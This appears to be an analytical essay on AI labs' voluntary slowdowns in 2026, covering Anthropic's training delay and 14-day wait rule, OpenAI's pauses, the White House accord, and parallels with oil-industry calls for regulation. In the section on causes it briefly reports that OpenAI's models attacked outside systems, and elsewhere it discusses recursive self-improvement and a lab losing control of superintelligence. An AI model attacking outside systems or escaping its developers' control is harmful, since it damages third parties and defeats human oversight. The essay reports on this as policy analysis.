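If Anthropic's research now moves at twice its speed before October 2025, the company would have to pause for 26 weeks of the coming year to cancel out the speedup. At 1.3 times the old speed, the low end of METR's range, it would have to pause for 12 weeks. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, and only for one part of its research. Unless the delay lasts much longer, the company will probably still progress faster in the coming year than it did before October 2025. Six weeks is also less than an eighth of what Amodei had hoped for, which was at least a year.

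Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

If a lab trains a new frontier model every 91 days, a 14-day wait gives its researchers 77 days with the newest model before the next one arrives. A 90-day wait leaves them one day, so nearly all their work depends on the previous model. The legally required 90-day wait could therefore slow the cycle substantially, while the voluntary 14-day wait is closer to a practice run.

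The same evening, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would change over time.

### What binds the companies?

The table separates what the companies did from what they said.

| When in 2026 | What happened | What kind of step it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Staff asked the US government to prepare for pacing | Words |
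| July and September | OpenAI paused training | Voluntary act; OpenAI decided when to resume |
| By early September | Anthropic paused some training and moved engineers to security | Voluntary act |
| 12 September | Amodei called for a slowdown; Altman and Musk agreed | Words, with promises to admit evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Promise without legal force |
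| October | Anthropic admitted METR's team; OpenAI cut internet access during frontier training | Voluntary acts |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining and adopted the 14-day wait | Voluntary acts |

None of these steps created a legal duty to slow down. Anthropic could create something close to one by writing the 14-day wait into its safety framework. SB 53 would then require the company to follow the framework until it changed it. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. He also wants a federal law that could block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

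Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI unveiled a personal assistant on the day of the accord. It had slowed work on Astra in August, but released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, so it had a new model to sell while it delayed the next one. The slowdown has affected some training runs, but customers have had little chance to notice it.

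### Who or what caused the pauses?

The incidents explain the early pauses best. OpenAI stopped training after each of its two most publicised failures, and Anthropic did so after its own. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's employees, much like Exxon's scientists, had the motive and the information to intervene but not the authority, and the company acted only after the failure it had been warned about.

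The letter probably influenced what the leaders proposed more than whether they acted. Amodei took his title from it, and the companies adopted its word, "pacing", which Axios called more anodyne than the alternatives. The letter also showed each lab that senior scientists at the others shared the worry, which made it less risky for a chief executive to suggest slowing down. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, so it is hard to attribute his position to the staff's influence.

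Coxon's resignation and the politicians seem to have affected the timing. Berkowitz did not think Amodei's essay was necessarily a reply to Coxon, but the essay came amid a surge of public and congressional anger. The most obvious reason six competitors signed the same page is that Trump wanted an agreement he could present as self-policing. I know of no company that has credited protesters with a pause, though protesters may have made the idea familiar to politicians and staff before the incidents made it more persuasive.

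The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, like Bill Gurley, suspected a commercial motive. He wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. A delay that only Anthropic observes doesn't fit this explanation, because it gives rivals time to catch up. Still, Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors had already paid the offer price.

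The November delay is the best evidence of insider influence, because no incident forced it. But Amodei, who announced it, was a founder and chief executive. Ordinary staff may have argued for the delay in private, and the 100 who changed jobs made it useful, but no public evidence shows that they could have secured it if Amodei had been reluctant.

### Too little or too much?

Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the laws that Amodei proposes but objects to the reasoning behind them. He writes that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger came close to saying in September, a lab could follow every procedure and still lose control of it.

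In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's figures as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. He notes that the labs could choose to stop. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and its benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves the judgement about safety with the company, and protest groups such as PauseAI US don't trust the industry to make it. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would take the decision away from the labs, but it is not law.

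David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, was among those who pushed back in May against a draft order giving the government 90 days to review powerful models before their release, PPC Land reports. In June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days. After the accord, Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. Trump himself argued against slowing down because he wanted America to keep its lead over China. Anthropic proposes slowing China as well, by blocking sales of the most advanced chips, and thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

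### Has anyone in the oil industry asked for this?

Oil company staff seem not to have written a comparable letter. Exxon's scientists wrote memos to their managers, and Caroline Dennett acted alone when she wrote to Shell's staff. Some chief executives came closer in 2015, when the heads of six European oil and gas companies, including BP, Shell and Total, jointly asked governments to put a price on carbon emissions. Like the AI staff, they wanted a rule that would bind their competitors too. A carbon price would reduce demand for oil, but it would hurt coal more, and all six companies sold gas, which competes with coal.

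Exxon also endorsed a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace published a secretly filmed interview in which an Exxon lobbyist said the tax would never happen and that supporting it was a useful talking point. Exxon's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. A company risks little by asking for a law it expects to fail, and one could suspect Anthropic of doing this while Trump is president. But Anthropic has also delayed a model without waiting for the law, whereas Exxon raised its output.

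The closest match in form came in 2020, when the pandemic drove down the oil price and the chief executives of two shale producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the Texas regulator to limit production across the state. They wanted to raise prices, not protect the climate, and the regulator turned them down. Their request shows why a call for everyone to slow down deserves some suspicion, since producers can profit when all of them hold back. AI labs might profit too, because each could sell its current model for longer before paying to train the next one. A lab that delayed alone would also save money, but it would risk losing customers to the others.
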